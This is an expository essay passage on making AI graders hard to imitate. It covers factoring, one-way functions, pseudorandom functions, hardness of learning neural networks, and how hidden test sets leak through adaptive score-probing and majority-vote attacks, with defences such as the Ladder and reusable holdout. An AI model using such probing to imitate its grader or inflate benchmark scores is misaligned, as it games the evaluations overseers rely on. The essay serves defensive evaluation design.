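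The grader has to choose r itself. If students could choose it, they would square a number, say 10, which gives 100 and leaves a remainder of 16, and then submit 16. They would pass every time without being able to judge anyone else's number.

### What it costs to find the factors

Costs for factoring methods usually come in the form

L(a, c) = exp(c (ln N)ᵃ (ln ln N)¹⁻ᵃ),

where a measures how quickly the work grows as N gets longer. At a = 0 the formula gives a power of the number of digits, which counts as efficient, and at a = 1 it is fully exponential. Thomé (2022), in *CSE291-14*, a set of lecture slides, gives the general number field sieve a = 1/3 and c = (64/9)^(1/3), or about 1.92, with a correction that vanishes as N grows.

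The formula is too crude to predict running times, but it can compare the work needed to factor numbers of different sizes. In September 2026 the Anthropic engineer Steve Weis used the AI model Claude to help factor an 896-bit number from a public challenge. This took about ten days and thousands of powerful chips, according to The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*. If we ignore the correction, a 1024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as that one, and a 2048-bit number about 35 billion times as much. On the same chips, the 2048-bit number would take about a billion years. A 2048-bit number has 617 decimal digits, the size the answer-key grader used. Hittmeir (2026), in *Private key sieves for improved attacks on RSA*, also judges the best general methods too slow for 2048-bit numbers.

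These estimates apply to well-chosen primes. If the two primes are close together, factoring can be quick. For example, if N = 8051, the next square above it is 90² = 8100, and the difference is 49, or 7². So N = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7)(90 + 7) = 83 × 97. Hittmeir's paper improves the best known time bound for factoring numbers of this type. Schneier (2026), in *Entries Tagged "RSA"*, describes another weak class, keys with long runs of zeros, which researchers have found in use.

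### Hard for whom, and how often

Complexity theorists distinguish two meanings of "hard". A problem is hard in the worst case if every efficient method fails on at least some inputs, and P ≠ NP is a claim about this kind of hardness. A problem is hard on average if every efficient method fails on a substantial share of inputs drawn at random from a stated distribution.

A grader needs average-case hardness, because an imitator that failed on one response in a billion would still be a superb imitator. Factoring shows how much worst-case and average-case hardness can differ. Trying only the 25 primes below 100 finds a factor for 88 per cent of whole numbers, so a grader that picked a random 600-digit number as N would usually get one with a small, easily found factor. Multiplying two large random primes to get N avoids this and also gives the grader the factors.

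Once N is fixed, quadratic residuosity is no harder to decide for the hardest r than for a typical one. Suppose a program predicts the verdict correctly for 51 per cent of random numbers with symbol +1. It must then output "accept" two percentage points more often for squares than for non-squares. To judge a particular r, we multiply it by the square of a random number s and take the remainder modulo N. The result is a random square if r is a square, and a random non-square with symbol +1 if it isn't. We run the program on fifty thousand of these results, each made with a new s, and count how often it outputs "accept". We then do the same with fifty thousand random squares, which anyone can make. If the two rates differ by less than one percentage point, r is probably a square. This procedure errs about once in a thousand times, and larger samples make errors rarer.

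A program that beats guessing by one percentage point can therefore be used to build a nearly perfect one. In the gearbox workshop, by contrast, a warning light raised the clerk's accuracy from 80 to 92 per cent, and repetition could not raise it further. For a fixed N, an efficient imitator of this grader either scores almost exactly 50 per cent or can be used to build one that scores almost 100. A developer who saw an imitator reach 52 per cent on a large enough sample should assume that the barrier is gone.

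Most hard tasks have no such guarantee. An exam question may be hard for a given model because nobody has yet found the trick, and models can now answer many benchmark questions that they once couldn't.

### From a hard problem to an unpredictable bit

Cryptographers have a general method for constructing verdicts of this kind from a one-way function, a function f that is efficient to compute but hard to reverse. Hard to reverse means that when an efficient method, which may use randomness, is given f(u) for a random n-bit input u, its chance of finding some input with the same output is below 1/nᶜ for every fixed power c, once n is large enough. Multiplying two large random primes is a candidate, but nobody has proved that any function is one-way.

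A one-way function lets a grader create a task whose answer it already knows. It draws u, publishes f(u) and keeps u. If f never gives the same output for two inputs, the published value determines u completely, and any verdict that depends on u and the visible input leaves no uncertainty. (If several inputs share an output, part of the barrier may be information-theoretic.)

The definition rules out recovering all of u, but an imitator may still be able to recover much of it. Take a one-way function f and build a new one that turns the pair (u, w) into the pair (f(u), w). The new function is still one-way, even though its output reveals w, which is half of its input. A grader that based its verdict on the first bit of w would be trivial to imitate. The answer-key grader's verdict depends on whether the middle digit of the smaller prime is odd. The last digit would not have worked, since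 large primes always end in an odd digit. The hardness of factoring alone does not imply that the parity of the middle digit is hard to predict.

An accept-or-reject verdict needs a hard-core bit, a single bit b(u) that is easy to compute from u but that no efficient method can predict from f(u) noticeably more than half the time. In 1989 Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin proved that every one-way function yields one after a small modification. The grader publishes f(u) and a random string t of the same length as u, and accepts if u has an odd number of 1s in the positions where t has a 1. With u = 1011 and t = 0110, the grader looks at the second and third positions of u, finds a 0 and a 1, and accepts.

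The proof uses a good predictor to reverse f. If the predictor were always right, an imitator could ask it about t = 1000, then 0100, and so on, and learn one bit of u each time. If the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time for random t, the imitator asks about a random t and then about the same t with the bit in one position flipped. The two true answers differ exactly when u has a 1 in that position. The two predictions are both right at least 80 per cent of the time, so a majority vote over many choices of t recovers the bit of u.

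This fails for a predictor that is right only 51 per cent of the time, because two of its predictions may almost never both be right. Goldreich and Levin solve this by guessing some of the answers. The imitator picks, say, twenty random strings and guesses the answer for each. Adding these strings together in different combinations gives about a million more, and the twenty guesses imply an answer for every one of them. Each comparison then needs only one prediction from the unreliable predictor. There are about a million ways to make the twenty guesses, few enough to try them all, and each leads to a candidate for u. The imitator applies f to every candidate and keeps one that gives the published value. So if f is one-way, no efficient predictor can have even a small lasting edge over chance.

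The resulting verdict has zero conditional entropy, yet an efficient imitator incurs about 1 bit of log loss in predicting it, the same as for a coin flip. No efficient test can distinguish a log of such verdicts, each for a newly drawn u and t, from a log with every verdict replaced by a coin flip.

Pseudorandom generators extend this to long sequences. Each is an efficient function that turns a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from a truly random one. Lenore Blum, Manuel Blum and Michael Shub designed one that repeatedly squares a number modulo N and outputs 1 for each odd result and 0 for each even one. With N = 77 and a start of 4, the results are 16, 25, 9 and 4, so the output is 0, 1, 1, 0 before the cycle repeats. With a six-hundred-digit N, the cycle is normally far too long to matter, and the three proved that predicting the next bit is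 as hard as the quadratic residuosity problem. Johan Håstad and colleagues later showed how to build a generator from any one-way function.

A grader can use a generator to turn one 128-bit seed into thousands of accept-or-reject choices, or to select answers for audit. Together, these choices contain no more information than the seed, as with the secret-key grader. The pseudorandom functions that grader uses are a further step in the same construction.

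### What the barrier rests on

A grader that relies on quadratic residuosity depends on several claims. If spotting squares is hard, so is factoring, because anyone with the factors can spot squares. If factoring products of random primes is hard, one-way functions exist, and if one-way functions exist, P ≠ NP. Nobody has proved the converse of any of these steps. A fast way to spot squares could make the grader predictable even if factoring stayed hard, and a fast way to factor could do so even if other one-way functions remained hard to invert.

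Anyone can check a proposed u by computing f(u), so the question "does some input beginning with 0 give this output?" is in NP. If P equalled NP, the imitator could answer it efficiently, fix the first bit, ask the same question about the second, and have a working input after n questions. cplxphil (2009), in *Fortnow's paper regarding the status of the P vs. NP problem*, a forum post, quotes the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow as saying that learning would also become easy, because a computer could find the smallest program that fits the data. An imitator could do this with a log of verdicts.

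P ≠ NP may not be enough for a grader, though. A grader with an answer key is in the position of a teacher in Russell Impagliazzo's 1995 survey, who wants to set problems that the young Gauss can't solve. If P ≠ NP but hard instances are very rare, the teacher has to work about as hard to find a problem as Gauss does to solve it. If hard instances are common but nobody can produce one along with its solution, the teacher can stump Gauss but has no answer to show the class. To write a problem quickly, keep the answer and be confident that Gauss won't find it, the teacher needs one-way functions to exist.

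A grader does not need public-key encryption such as RSA, in which anyone can lock a message with a published key but only the holder of a private key can open it. If every public-key system failed, some other one-way function might still provide hard-core bits. Impagliazzo called a world with one-way functions but no public-key encryption Minicrypt.

Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory's 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023) describes meta-complexity, the study of how hard it is to determine how hard problems are. It links that question to how often hard problems are hard and how difficult it is to spot hidden patterns in data that look random. In 2020 Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass made the connection precise by proving that one-way functions exist if and only if it is hard, on average, to find the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within a set time. An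 imitator faces much the same task when it looks for a rule behind a list of verdicts.

Graders need unproved assumptions only because they are meant to use little computation. In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved that computers can solve some problems within a given time limit but not within a much shorter one. A grader that uses far more computation on each verdict than the imitator has available could therefore be provably hard to imitate. But the theorem guarantees only that any much faster method fails on some inputs, and this type of grader is no use against a model with more computing power than its evaluator.

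### How close a proof is

P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when *Dual proofs of the longstanding 'VP versus VNP' conjecture*, in Quanta Magazine, reported proofs of a related conjecture. Leslie Valiant made that conjecture in 1979 about formulas built from addition and multiplication. For a table of two rows and two columns, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Both are also defined for larger tables. Mathematicians have long had a fast way to compute determinants. OpenAI and Anthropic proved in November that permanents have no comparable shortcut. The number of additions and multiplications needed to compute them grows faster than any power of the table's size.

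NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes the Anthropic paper as saying it resolves VP versus VNP, not P versus NP. An algorithm can do more with its input than add and multiply, so the proof leaves open whether some other method is fast. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* suggests that the proof's techniques may help with P versus NP, and notes that several of that week's results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors, which generalise matrices.

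Root.cz also reports that Scott Aaronson now feels, for the first time, that a proof of P ≠ NP may not be far off. Fortnow is more sceptical. In a December 2026 blog post, *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, he wrote that he believes P ≠ NP but sees no good approach to proving it, and repeated an old prediction: "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine". In *The Status of the P versus NP Problem*, Fortnow (2009) recalled that when he began graduate school in the mid-1980s, many researchers wrongly expected a new field called circuit complexity to settle the question soon. By contrast, a reader commenting on the blog Computational Complexity in June 2026 argued that the shortest proof might combine ideas from three or four areas that no single person has mastered, which would give AI an advantage. The tensor results make that argument seem stronger.

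Aaronson and Fortnow disagree about when a proof will come, but the date matters little to a grader. A proof of P ≠ NP would leave the grader's other assumptions unproved. A proof of P = NP would matter more, but it might not immediately help an imitator. The cryptographer Nicky Mouha says in *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan, that P = NP would make almost all cryptography breakable in theory, though not necessarily in practice.

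### How these barriers fall

Some advances in theory leave every practical barrier in place. In November 2026 Google's agent system Cogentic improved a guarantee on factoring time that had stood since 1992. The usual estimate of the number field sieve's running time relies on unproved assumptions about how certain numbers behave, and the best running time that mathematicians had proved for any method was L(1/2, 1). Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026) reports that Cogentic proved L(1/3, 105). The smaller first number means slower growth, but the 105 is so large that, ignoring the smaller terms, the new guarantee beats the old one only for numbers with more than about eighteen trillion digits.

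Other attacks avoid the hard problem instead of solving it. RSA is also a system for digital signatures. The signer publishes N and an exponent e, and keeps a matching exponent d secret. To sign a number m, the signer raises it to the power d and takes the remainder modulo N. Anyone can then raise the signature to the power e modulo N and check that the result is m. *A Bleichenbacher bit-by-bit oracle attack from partial message knowledge* (2026) explains that RSA's protection comes from the assumption that undoing the public operation is essentially as hard as factoring N.

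A forger who can get signatures from the signer has an easier task. For instance, multiplying the signatures of 4 and 5 gives a valid signature of 20 without using d. In September 2026 researchers carried out a far more elaborate forgery against 1024-bit RSA. Schneier reports that it took 1,380 core-years (one core-year is one processor core running for a year). In November Google DeepMind announced that two AI agents, working with cryptographers, had repeated the forgery in 3.2 days, using 391 core-years of computation. *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026) attributes most of the reduction to better code and organisation. The agents wrote about 33,500 lines of code and ran 336 distributed experiments.

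The attack requires the signing service to answer about four billion requests and to sign data that the attacker has chosen. DeepMind ran it against a software simulation of a signing device, with a test problem known in advance. Standard padding, which surrounds a message with fixed bytes before signing, does not hinder the attack if the attacker controls at least 65 of the 128 bytes. The attack as described does not work if the device itself hashes the message, scrambling it into a short fixed-length string, before signing. Nobody recovered the private key. Antipov reports an estimate of 500,000 to a million core-years for factoring the same N directly, so the forgery took less than a thousandth of the computation needed to find the key.

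That comparison matters for graders because an imitator also needs only the evaluator's outputs, not the key. A proof that the hidden data is hard to find does not show that the verdicts are hard to reproduce, particularly if the imitator can query the evaluator billions of times.

DeepMind's other result is a method for factoring many 1024-bit numbers together. A shared preparation stage, which takes about as much work as factoring one number, would reduce the work for each number after that by a factor of about 30. Factoring a hundred numbers would then take roughly as much work as factoring four separately. This estimate comes from a mathematical model, since nobody has yet implemented the method. If it holds up, publishing a new N for every task protects a grader much less than one might expect, because the imitator can spread the preparation over all of them. Kovacs (2026) reports in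 *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure in practice despite both results.

### Quantum computers

Making N longer would not stop a large enough quantum computer. In 1994 Peter Shor published an efficient quantum algorithm for factoring, and N = 21 shows how it works. The algorithm starts with a number, say 2, and finds the period of its powers modulo 21. The remainders are 2, 4, 8, 16, 11, 1 and then repeat, so the period is 6. The power halfway through the period is 2³ = 8, and its neighbours are 7 and 9. Their greatest common divisors with 21 are 7 and 3, which are the factors of 21. (Some starting numbers don't work, in which case the algorithm tries another.) An ordinary computer can do every step quickly except finding the period, which may have hundreds of digits when N is long. A quantum computer can process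 a huge range of powers in superposition and use interference to find the period. An imitator that knows the factors can judge squares as quickly as the grader does.

The difficulty is building the quantum computer. Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* gives a 2012 estimate that breaking 2048-bit RSA would take a billion physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, and a 2019 estimate of 20 million. Notebookcheck reports a later Google estimate of about one million noisy qubits running for seven days. According to Physics World's *new findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*, today's machines are still too small and error-prone, but recent results suggest the threat may arrive sooner than many scientists predicted.

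Shor's algorithm relies on the repeating pattern in the powers, and many candidate one-way functions have no such pattern. Against those functions, the best general quantum attack known is a faster search, which cuts 2¹²⁸ tries to about 2⁶⁴. A grader can compensate by using a key twice as long.

Cryptographers have been moving to "post-quantum" systems, which use other hard problems, often about geometric grids called lattices. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some of these lattice problems. According to a company statement reproduced in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, the algorithm is faster than earlier methods only for keys much larger than any in use, and much slower at real sizes. The result still lowered Anthropic's long-term confidence in lattices with extra algebraic structure, which two of the current standards depend on. Its other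 papers raised its confidence in lattices without that structure.

Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who argues that this is a good time for AI to become skilled at breaking codes, because the world is still choosing its new standards and people will have more reason to trust the problems that survive the attacks. The argument is sound for standards that have years to mature, but a developer choosing a hard problem for a grader today has to do so before the testing is over.

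### Knowing when the barrier has gone

In late November rumours spread that an AI company had broken 2048-bit RSA. Aaronson had written that he was virtually certain that the AI companies were holding back results that would break some cryptography now in use. According to Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026), he added that this was far from a fast factoring method. The rumour was not borne out, but Aaronson's more cautious claim was. OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They have not disclosed the methods, but say that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards.

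Spies can record encrypted messages now and read them years later, once they can break the encryption, a strategy that CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* calls "Harvest Now Decrypt Later". Graders are less vulnerable to this because a model in training needs to predict the verdict when it writes its response. A way to work out last year's verdicts helps the model only if the grader still relies on the same secret or the same hard problem.

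But the developer does have to know that the problem is still hard on the day of grading, and published attacks may be a poor guide to that. OpenAI and Anthropic found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. A grader that depends on a hard problem may therefore lose its protection against the most capable models first, before anyone outside the company training them knows the problem has become easier.

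## What happens when the grader reuses the same secret?

The secret-key grader also eventually depends on a hard problem. It uses one random 128-bit key for all its verdicts, and each verdict on a new response rules out about half of the remaining keys.

### Counting the keys that survive

After m verdicts, about 2^(128−m) wrong keys remain.

| Verdicts seen | Wrong keys left, on average |
|---|---|
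| 0 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| 100 | 270 million |
| 128 | 1 |
| 148 | One millionth |

When the average number of surviving wrong keys is one millionth, the chance that any wrong key has survived is about one in a million. A single step of reinforcement learning often uses several hundred graded responses, so a model in training could pass this point almost at once.

All the verdicts together hold no more information than the key. If an imitator with unlimited computing power predicted a million of them in turn, its expected log loss would therefore total at most 128 bits, nearly all of it from the first 130 verdicts or so. A million verdicts from the coin grader would cost it a million bits. (A grader whose verdicts are more predictable gives its key away more slowly. If it accepts 99 per cent of responses, each verdict carries only about 0.08 bits, and the imitator typically needs about 1,800 of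 them.)

If the function has no weakness, the imitator can find the surviving key only by trying keys one by one, which can take up to 2¹²⁸ trials. A computer that tested a billion billion keys a second would need up to ten trillion years. From about the 148th verdict onwards, only the difficulty of this search protects the grader.

Learning theorists have a more general version of the count. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, gives it for a learner that knows a finite list H of possible rules, one of which produces the verdicts. If the learner picks any rule that fits

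m = (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ))

random examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ its rule is wrong on at most a share ε of new cases. The proof is short. A rule that is wrong more often than ε fits m examples with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, and adding up this probability over all the rules in H gives at most δ. With 2¹²⁸ keys, 1 per cent error and 99 per cent confidence, m comes to about 9,300.

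This is far more than 148 because the formula allows for rules that are nearly the same. A wrong key that disagreed with the true one on only 2 per cent of responses would take many verdicts to rule out. The formula also applies to graders that don't use cryptography. A grader network with a million 16-bit weights has at most 2^16,000,000 possible settings, so about 1.1 billion verdicts are always enough to learn its behaviour to within 1 per cent. A larger secret therefore takes more verdicts to learn, but the number grows only in proportion to the secret's length in bits.

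### Verdicts that no efficient learner can predict

Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined pseudorandom functions in the 1980s with a test. An efficient program can query any input, choosing each one based on earlier outputs. The outputs come either from the keyed function, with a random key, or from a table filled in by coin flips. The function is pseudorandom if no such program can distinguish the two cases with more than a negligible advantage over guessing.

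They also showed how to build a pseudorandom function from a pseudorandom generator, and so from any one-way function. Suppose the generator stretches a 128-bit string to 256 bits. The grader starts with its 128-bit key and reads the response one bit at a time. At each step it applies the generator to the current string and keeps the left half of the output if the bit is 0, or the right half if it is 1. For the input 101, it keeps the right half, then the left, then the right. The first bit of the final string is the verdict. A 1,000-bit response takes 1,000 steps to grade, even though there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible responses of that length.

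Leslie Valiant pointed out in 1984 that pseudorandom functions are hard to learn. Suppose an efficient learner could study a log of verdicts and then predict new ones with 51 per cent accuracy. A program could use the learner to tell the keyed function from a table of coin flips, by running it on some of the outputs and checking its predictions on fresh inputs. No learner can beat 50 per cent on inputs it hasn't seen if the outputs are coin flips, so a lasting 51 per cent would reveal the keyed function. By definition, no efficient program can do this, so no such learner can exist. Servedio notes that the argument still holds when the learner chooses its own inputs, as a model in training does.

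The guarantee covers only new responses. If the same task comes up twice, a model can repeat the response that passed the first time, and it will pass again. Many training runs repeat tasks several times, so a deterministic grader with a fixed key can lose its protection even if the model has learned nothing about the key.

### Why a good learner would break a cipher

Michael Kearns and Valiant used public-key encryption to reach a similar conclusion in a setting where the imitator can make its own labelled examples without consulting the grader. Servedio describes their argument as follows.

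1. Alice publishes an encryption function that anyone can compute, and keeps the key that reverses it.
2. Eve, an eavesdropper, picks a message x and encrypts it to get y. The pair (y, x) is an example of correct decryption, although Eve can't decrypt anything.
3. Eve makes thousands of these pairs and trains a learner to predict x from y.
4. If the learner succeeded, Eve could read messages that other people send to Alice. So if the cipher is secure, no efficient learner can succeed.

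RSA with exponent 3 gives an example small enough to do by hand. Alice picks the primes 5 and 11, publishes N = 55 and keeps the decryption exponent, 27, secret. To encrypt 7, Eve computes 7³ = 343, which leaves 13 when divided by 55, so her first example is (13, 7). A grader that held the exponent could raise 13 to the power 27, take the remainder modulo 55, get 7 and accept because 7 is odd. Eve can label as many examples as she likes with this grader's verdicts if she chooses each number herself and then encrypts it. But when N is large, she can't judge a number that somebody else has encrypted.

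A grader can be hard to learn even if its computation is simple. Raising a number to a large power normally takes a long chain of multiplications, but Kearns and Valiant moved most of that work into the input. Instead of 13 alone, the grader receives 13 and the results of repeatedly squaring it modulo 55, which are 4, 16, 36 and 31. Since 27 = 1 + 2 + 8 + 16, the grader only has to multiply the first, second, fourth and fifth numbers on the list. Their product is 58,032, which again leaves 7 modulo 55. Only the choice of which numbers to multiply is secret, and the longer input doesn't help Eve find it because she could have done the squaring herself.

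Kearns and Valiant used this trick to show that some quite simple kinds of rule have no efficient general learner, if certain problems related to factoring are hard. One kind is circuits with a few layers of majority gates, each of which outputs 1 when most of its inputs are 1. These circuits resemble small neural networks.

The result depends on the grader giving only its final answer. If the grader in the example also published its running products (13, 52, 2 and 7), Eve could see which numbers it had multiplied and read off the exponent. Joshi, Magen and colleagues (2026) study this effect in *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers*, using rules that produce a chain of bits, each computed by applying a threshold to a weighted sum of the earlier bits. Under cryptographic assumptions, such rules are hard to learn from final answers alone, but an efficient learner exists if every example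 shows the intermediate steps of one consistent method. Learning can become hard again when the steps come from two methods that always agree on the answer. A grader that explains its verdicts, as many language-model graders do, may therefore remove a computational barrier to imitation that would remain if it gave only verdicts.

### When both the grader and the imitator are neural networks

A quantum computer could break RSA and every hardness result that relies on it, so later work moved to other problems. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) uses one called learning with rounding. The paper considers ReLU networks, in which each unit outputs the sum of its weighted inputs, or zero if the sum is negative. It shows that if learning with rounding is hard enough, no efficient algorithm can learn every small ReLU network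 with two hidden layers from random examples, even when the examples contain no errors.

In November 2026, a new proof gave this kind of result stronger support. *Information Loss Is All You Need* (Qian, 2026) uses a secret list of N numbers, each between 0 and q − 1 for some prime q. An input is a random table of such numbers. To compute the label, the grader multiplies the table by the secret list modulo q, mixes the results in a fixed, public way, divides each by q and rounds down. It then adds the rounded numbers and takes the remainder modulo q. The same input always gets the same label. The rounding discards enough information to hide the secret without added noise.

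Qian shows that a ReLU network of modest size with two hidden layers can compute these labels exactly. If the labels are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, always answering one half gives a squared error of about 0.083. A learner that got the error down to 0.01 at least two times in three, for every secret, would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for finding approximately shortest vectors in every lattice. The proof therefore connects worst-case hardness to average-case hardness: if some lattices are hard even for quantum computers, typical secrets are hard to learn. Anthropic's November algorithm had lowered confidence in lattices with extra algebraic structure, but this proof uses general lattices, without that structure.

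The counting argument works here too. Each wrong secret matches each label with probability 1/q, so the probability that any wrong secret fits all of N + 3 examples is below 1/q³, or about one in a million for q = 101. Someone who could try every secret would therefore need only slightly more than N examples, but an efficient learner fails however many it gets.

The right architecture therefore guarantees very little for a neural imitator of a neural grader. The imitator could have exactly the same design as the grader, and settings that would reproduce every verdict could exist, but it could still have no feasible way to find them. A larger network or a longer log of verdicts would not help.

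These proofs don't show that ordinary reward models are hard to imitate. Their networks have weights chosen to hide a secret, and the inputs are random numbers rather than English text. A reward model gets its weights by training on people's ratings, so similar training on the reward model's verdicts will probably find something close to those weights. An imitator may also be able to choose its inputs, a case Qian's theorem does not cover. Chen and colleagues mention an efficient method that uses chosen inputs to recover any network with one hidden layer. They also prove, under standard assumptions, that some networks with a larger fixed number of layers can't be recovered efficiently this way.

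### How scores give away a test set

Hidden test sets are a much more common kind of fixed secret. A developer submits a model's answers, and the organiser compares them with stored labels and reports the share that are right. Suppose the test has 4,000 yes-or-no questions. The developer can submit any list of answers, then change one answer and submit again. If the score rises, the new answer is right, and if it falls, the old one was. By repeating this for each question, the developer learns every label after 4,001 submissions without having worked on the task.

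Recovering the secret from the scores requires no difficult computation, because a score is a count of matching labels, which is about the easiest kind of function to work backwards from. A pseudorandom function, by contrast, mixes its key into each verdict so thoroughly that a change in the output gives no usable clue to the key.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a faster way to inflate a score. The participant submits k random lists of answers, discards those that score below 50 per cent, and answers each question by majority vote among the rest. With 4,000 labels, the remaining lists are right about 50.6 per cent of the time on average. The vote combines these small advantages, so 1,000 random lists produce a final list that scores about 61 per cent, though it would score 50 per cent on new questions. The inflation grows roughly in proportion to √(k/n), where n is the number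 of labels. Blum and Hardt simulated this attack on 12,000 random labels, of which the leaderboard used 4,000, and the final list did no better than chance on the other 8,000.

The problem arises because the last submission depends on the earlier scores. If participants fixed all their submissions in advance, 4,000 labels would be enough to score 2.4 million of them, with a 1 per cent chance that any score was off by more than five percentage points. Statisticians call questions adaptive when the person asking bases them on earlier answers, and such questions can use up a test set thousands of times faster than questions fixed in advance.

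Kaggle, which runs machine-learning competitions, deals with this by splitting the labels into a public part and a private part. Participants see scores on the public part during the competition, and scores on the private part determine the final ranking. This works as long as the private part gets little use. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organisers of the ARC Prize, a reasoning competition, acknowledged that by 2024 they had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks.

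### Answering questions without using up the data

*The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) showed how an organiser can answer many more adaptive questions from the same hidden data. Its algorithm, Thresholdout, needs a training set that the analyst may study freely and a holdout set that stays hidden. It computes the answer to each question on both sets. If the two answers agree to within a threshold, it returns the training set's answer, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout. If they differ by more than that, it returns the holdout's answer with a little random noise and deducts one from a budget. Once the budget runs out, the organiser has to replace the holdout.

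The noise provides differential privacy, which means that swapping any single example in the data would barely change the probability of any set of answers. The analyst therefore can't detect individual examples or tailor a model to them. KDnuggets' *Big Idea To Avoid Overfitting* (2015) reports a proof that analyses with this property give statistically valid findings. According to *The Generic Holdout*, n examples can support exponentially many questions if the analyst fixes them in advance, about n if the organiser answers adaptive questions naively, and about n² with the reusable holdout.

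In general, an efficient organiser can't accurately answer many more than n² adaptive questions. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proved that if one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can stay accurate on slightly more than n³ adaptive questions about an unknown population. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered this limit to about n², which Dwork and colleagues' methods achieve.

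The computational limit in these theorems applies to the organiser. The analyst who defeats the organiser is efficient in every case, and uses a technique for catching film pirates. A studio can watermark each customer's copy differently so that, even if several customers mix their copies, it can trace the result to at least one of them. In the proof, the organiser's hidden examples correspond to the pirates' copies, and its answers to the mixed film. The analyst traces one example, leaves it out of later questions and traces the next. Once the analyst knows almost the whole sample, they ask a question on which that sample misrepresents the population.

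The organiser could escape the attack by noticing how a question treats examples outside its sample. The analyst prevents this by encrypting that part of each question, which relies on one-way functions. Cryptography therefore protects the analyst from the organiser here, whereas it protected the secret-key grader from its imitator.

| Organiser's computing power | Size of each example | Adaptive questions it can answer accurately | Does the limit need an unproved assumption? |
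|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient | Too many possible examples to list | About n² | Yes, that one-way functions exist |
| Unlimited | Well below n² bits | Can be exponentially many | No such limit applies |
| Unlimited | About n² bits or more | About n² | No |

The last row holds without any assumption because examples that long have room for a new encryption key for every question. Some real data has this shape, such as the genetic studies Hardt and Ullman mention, which often have hundreds of patients and millions of positions in the genome.

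### Reporting only the best score

A competition organiser only needs to know how good the best submission is, and Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm takes advantage of this. The organiser sets a margin, say five percentage points. If a submission beats the previous best by more than the margin, the organiser publishes its score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin. Otherwise the organiser repeats the old best score.

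A score can rise by five points at most about twenty times, so a participant gets new information from only a few submissions. By Blum and Hardt's count, the feedback on 1,000 submissions fits into about 360 bits. The exact scores of 1,000 random lists would carry about 7,000 bits, more than enough to determine 4,000 labels. The error in the best score is at most of order (log(k)/n)^(1/3), which grows very slowly with the number of submissions k. The exact guarantee is loose for small tests. With 4,000 labels, 1,000 submissions and a five-point margin, the published best is guaranteed only to be within about 23 points of the truth, with 99 per cent confidence. The Ladder did much better in Blum and Hardt's simulated attack, where a version that sets its own margin showed only a small bias.

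Blum and Hardt also reran a real Kaggle competition with 1,785 submissions, and the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle had. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition anyway. They suggest this is because participants who only check whether a new model clearly beats their previous best are in effect running the Ladder on themselves.

Wider evidence is also fairly reassuring. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, cite a study of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions that found little severe overfitting. When other researchers built new versions of well-known image tests, accuracy shifted but the ranking of models mostly stayed the same. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes an explanation by Arora and Zhang, who ask how many bits are needed to describe a model to a referee who knows the field but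 nothing that could have leaked from the test. If 100 bits are enough, the model's score on 50,000 test examples is within three percentage points of the truth with 99 per cent confidence, because 100 bits can distinguish at most 2¹⁰⁰ models.

Allouah and Duchi doubt that this reassurance extends to benchmarks that report several scores. A submission that is mediocre overall may still be the best for someone who cares mostly about safety and cost, for example, so many more submissions can set a record and receive new feedback. The test-set size needed for k submissions grows like log k when the number of criteria is fixed, but like √k when the number of criteria is about log k. For 32,768 submissions, log₂ k is 15 and √k is about 181, though the actual test-set sizes also depend on constants.

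A version of the majority-vote attack was tested on four language-model benchmarks. Each submission was a random rule for sending questions to one of two models. In one condition, the attacker saw only new records for the overall score. In the other, it saw the task scores of any submission that no earlier one had matched or beaten on every task. Showing task scores roughly doubled the average gap between scores on the reused and held-out data, from 4.1 to 8.4 percentage points. On the benchmark HELM Lite, the attacker came first on the reused data but not on the held-out data in 0.8 per cent of trials with overall records and 99.2 per cent with task scores. It is not known how often this problem arises in ordinary development. A grader that reports a mark for every rubric item gives similarly detailed feedback, and reinforcement learning exploits feedback much more persistently than most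 competition entrants do.

### Making a secret last longer

The simplest protection is to issue fewer verdicts. The inflation from majority voting grows with √(k/n), so cutting the number of submissions to a quarter halves the inflation. Such limits depend on the organiser's ability to tell participants apart. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of labels the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds.

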